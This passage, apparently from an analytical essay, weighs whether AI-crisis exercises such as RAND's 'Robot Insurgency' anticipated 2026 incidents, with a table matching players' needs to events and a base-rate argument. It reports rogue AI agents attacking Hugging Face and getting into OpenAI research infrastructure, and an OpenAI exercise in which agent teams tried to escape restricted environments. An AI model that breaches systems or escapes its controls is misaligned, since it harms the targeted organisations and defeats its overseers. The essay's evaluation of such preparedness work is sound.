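- Courts and legislatures became involved while companies were still investigating. California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. A company that expects a lawsuit may be less willing to share what it knows, and none of the main exercises put players in that position.

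The organisers may have been right to choose worse events. A cabinet has little reason to rehearse a break-in at a statistics portal, and a year without a disaster is weak evidence that none will come. But players who see only disasters don't practise judging whether a small incident is the start of something larger, which was the main problem for Australian officials in September.

### Counting the misses as well

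The table takes the complete list of needs from one exercise, Robot Insurgency, and matches each with the closest event. This is fairer than picking only the resemblances from this record, which could easily suggest that the exercises had predicted 2026. RAND published the results of Robot Insurgency nine months before the attack on Hugging Face. The judgements in the last column are debatable.

| What players wanted | Closest event in 2026 | Match |
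|---|---|---|
| Faster attribution | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack | Close |
| A way to shut down compromised machines | Services Australia took one portal offline | Weak |
| A way to strike back at rogue agents | No clear example | None |
| Backups for infrastructure | The November outages, apparently without an attacker | Partial |
| A channel to China | The September agreement, though the victims described here were not Chinese | Partial |
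| AI defences | Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI | Close |
| Plans for communicating with the public | Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first | Partial |
| Communications that the agents could not have compromised | Agents got into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Unclear |

Two of the eight needs have a close match. If the exercise contained no insight and each need had a 30% chance of closely resembling something in a busy year, there would still be about a 74% chance of at least two close matches. Two matches are therefore very little evidence that the exercise anticipated anything.

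Broad needs are also easier to match to later events. Victims of ordinary cyberattacks want to know who attacked them too, and players in RAND's 1995 exercises had the same problem. To measure what an AI exercise adds, researchers could ask security specialists to list the likely gaps without playing. Someone who doesn't know which list came from the exercise could then compare both lists with later events.

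It is even harder to show that an exercise helped anyone respond. OpenAI's statement about its preparedness exercises, repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, does not link them to any incident. The company does say that a more technical exercise during the September pause, in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from its restricted research environments, led to repairs and better monitoring. The agents attacked real systems, so each success identified a fault that engineers could fix. To make a similar case for its discussion-based exercises, OpenAI would have to say whether its staff had rehearsed an escape from a test environment before July, and what they did differently because of it.
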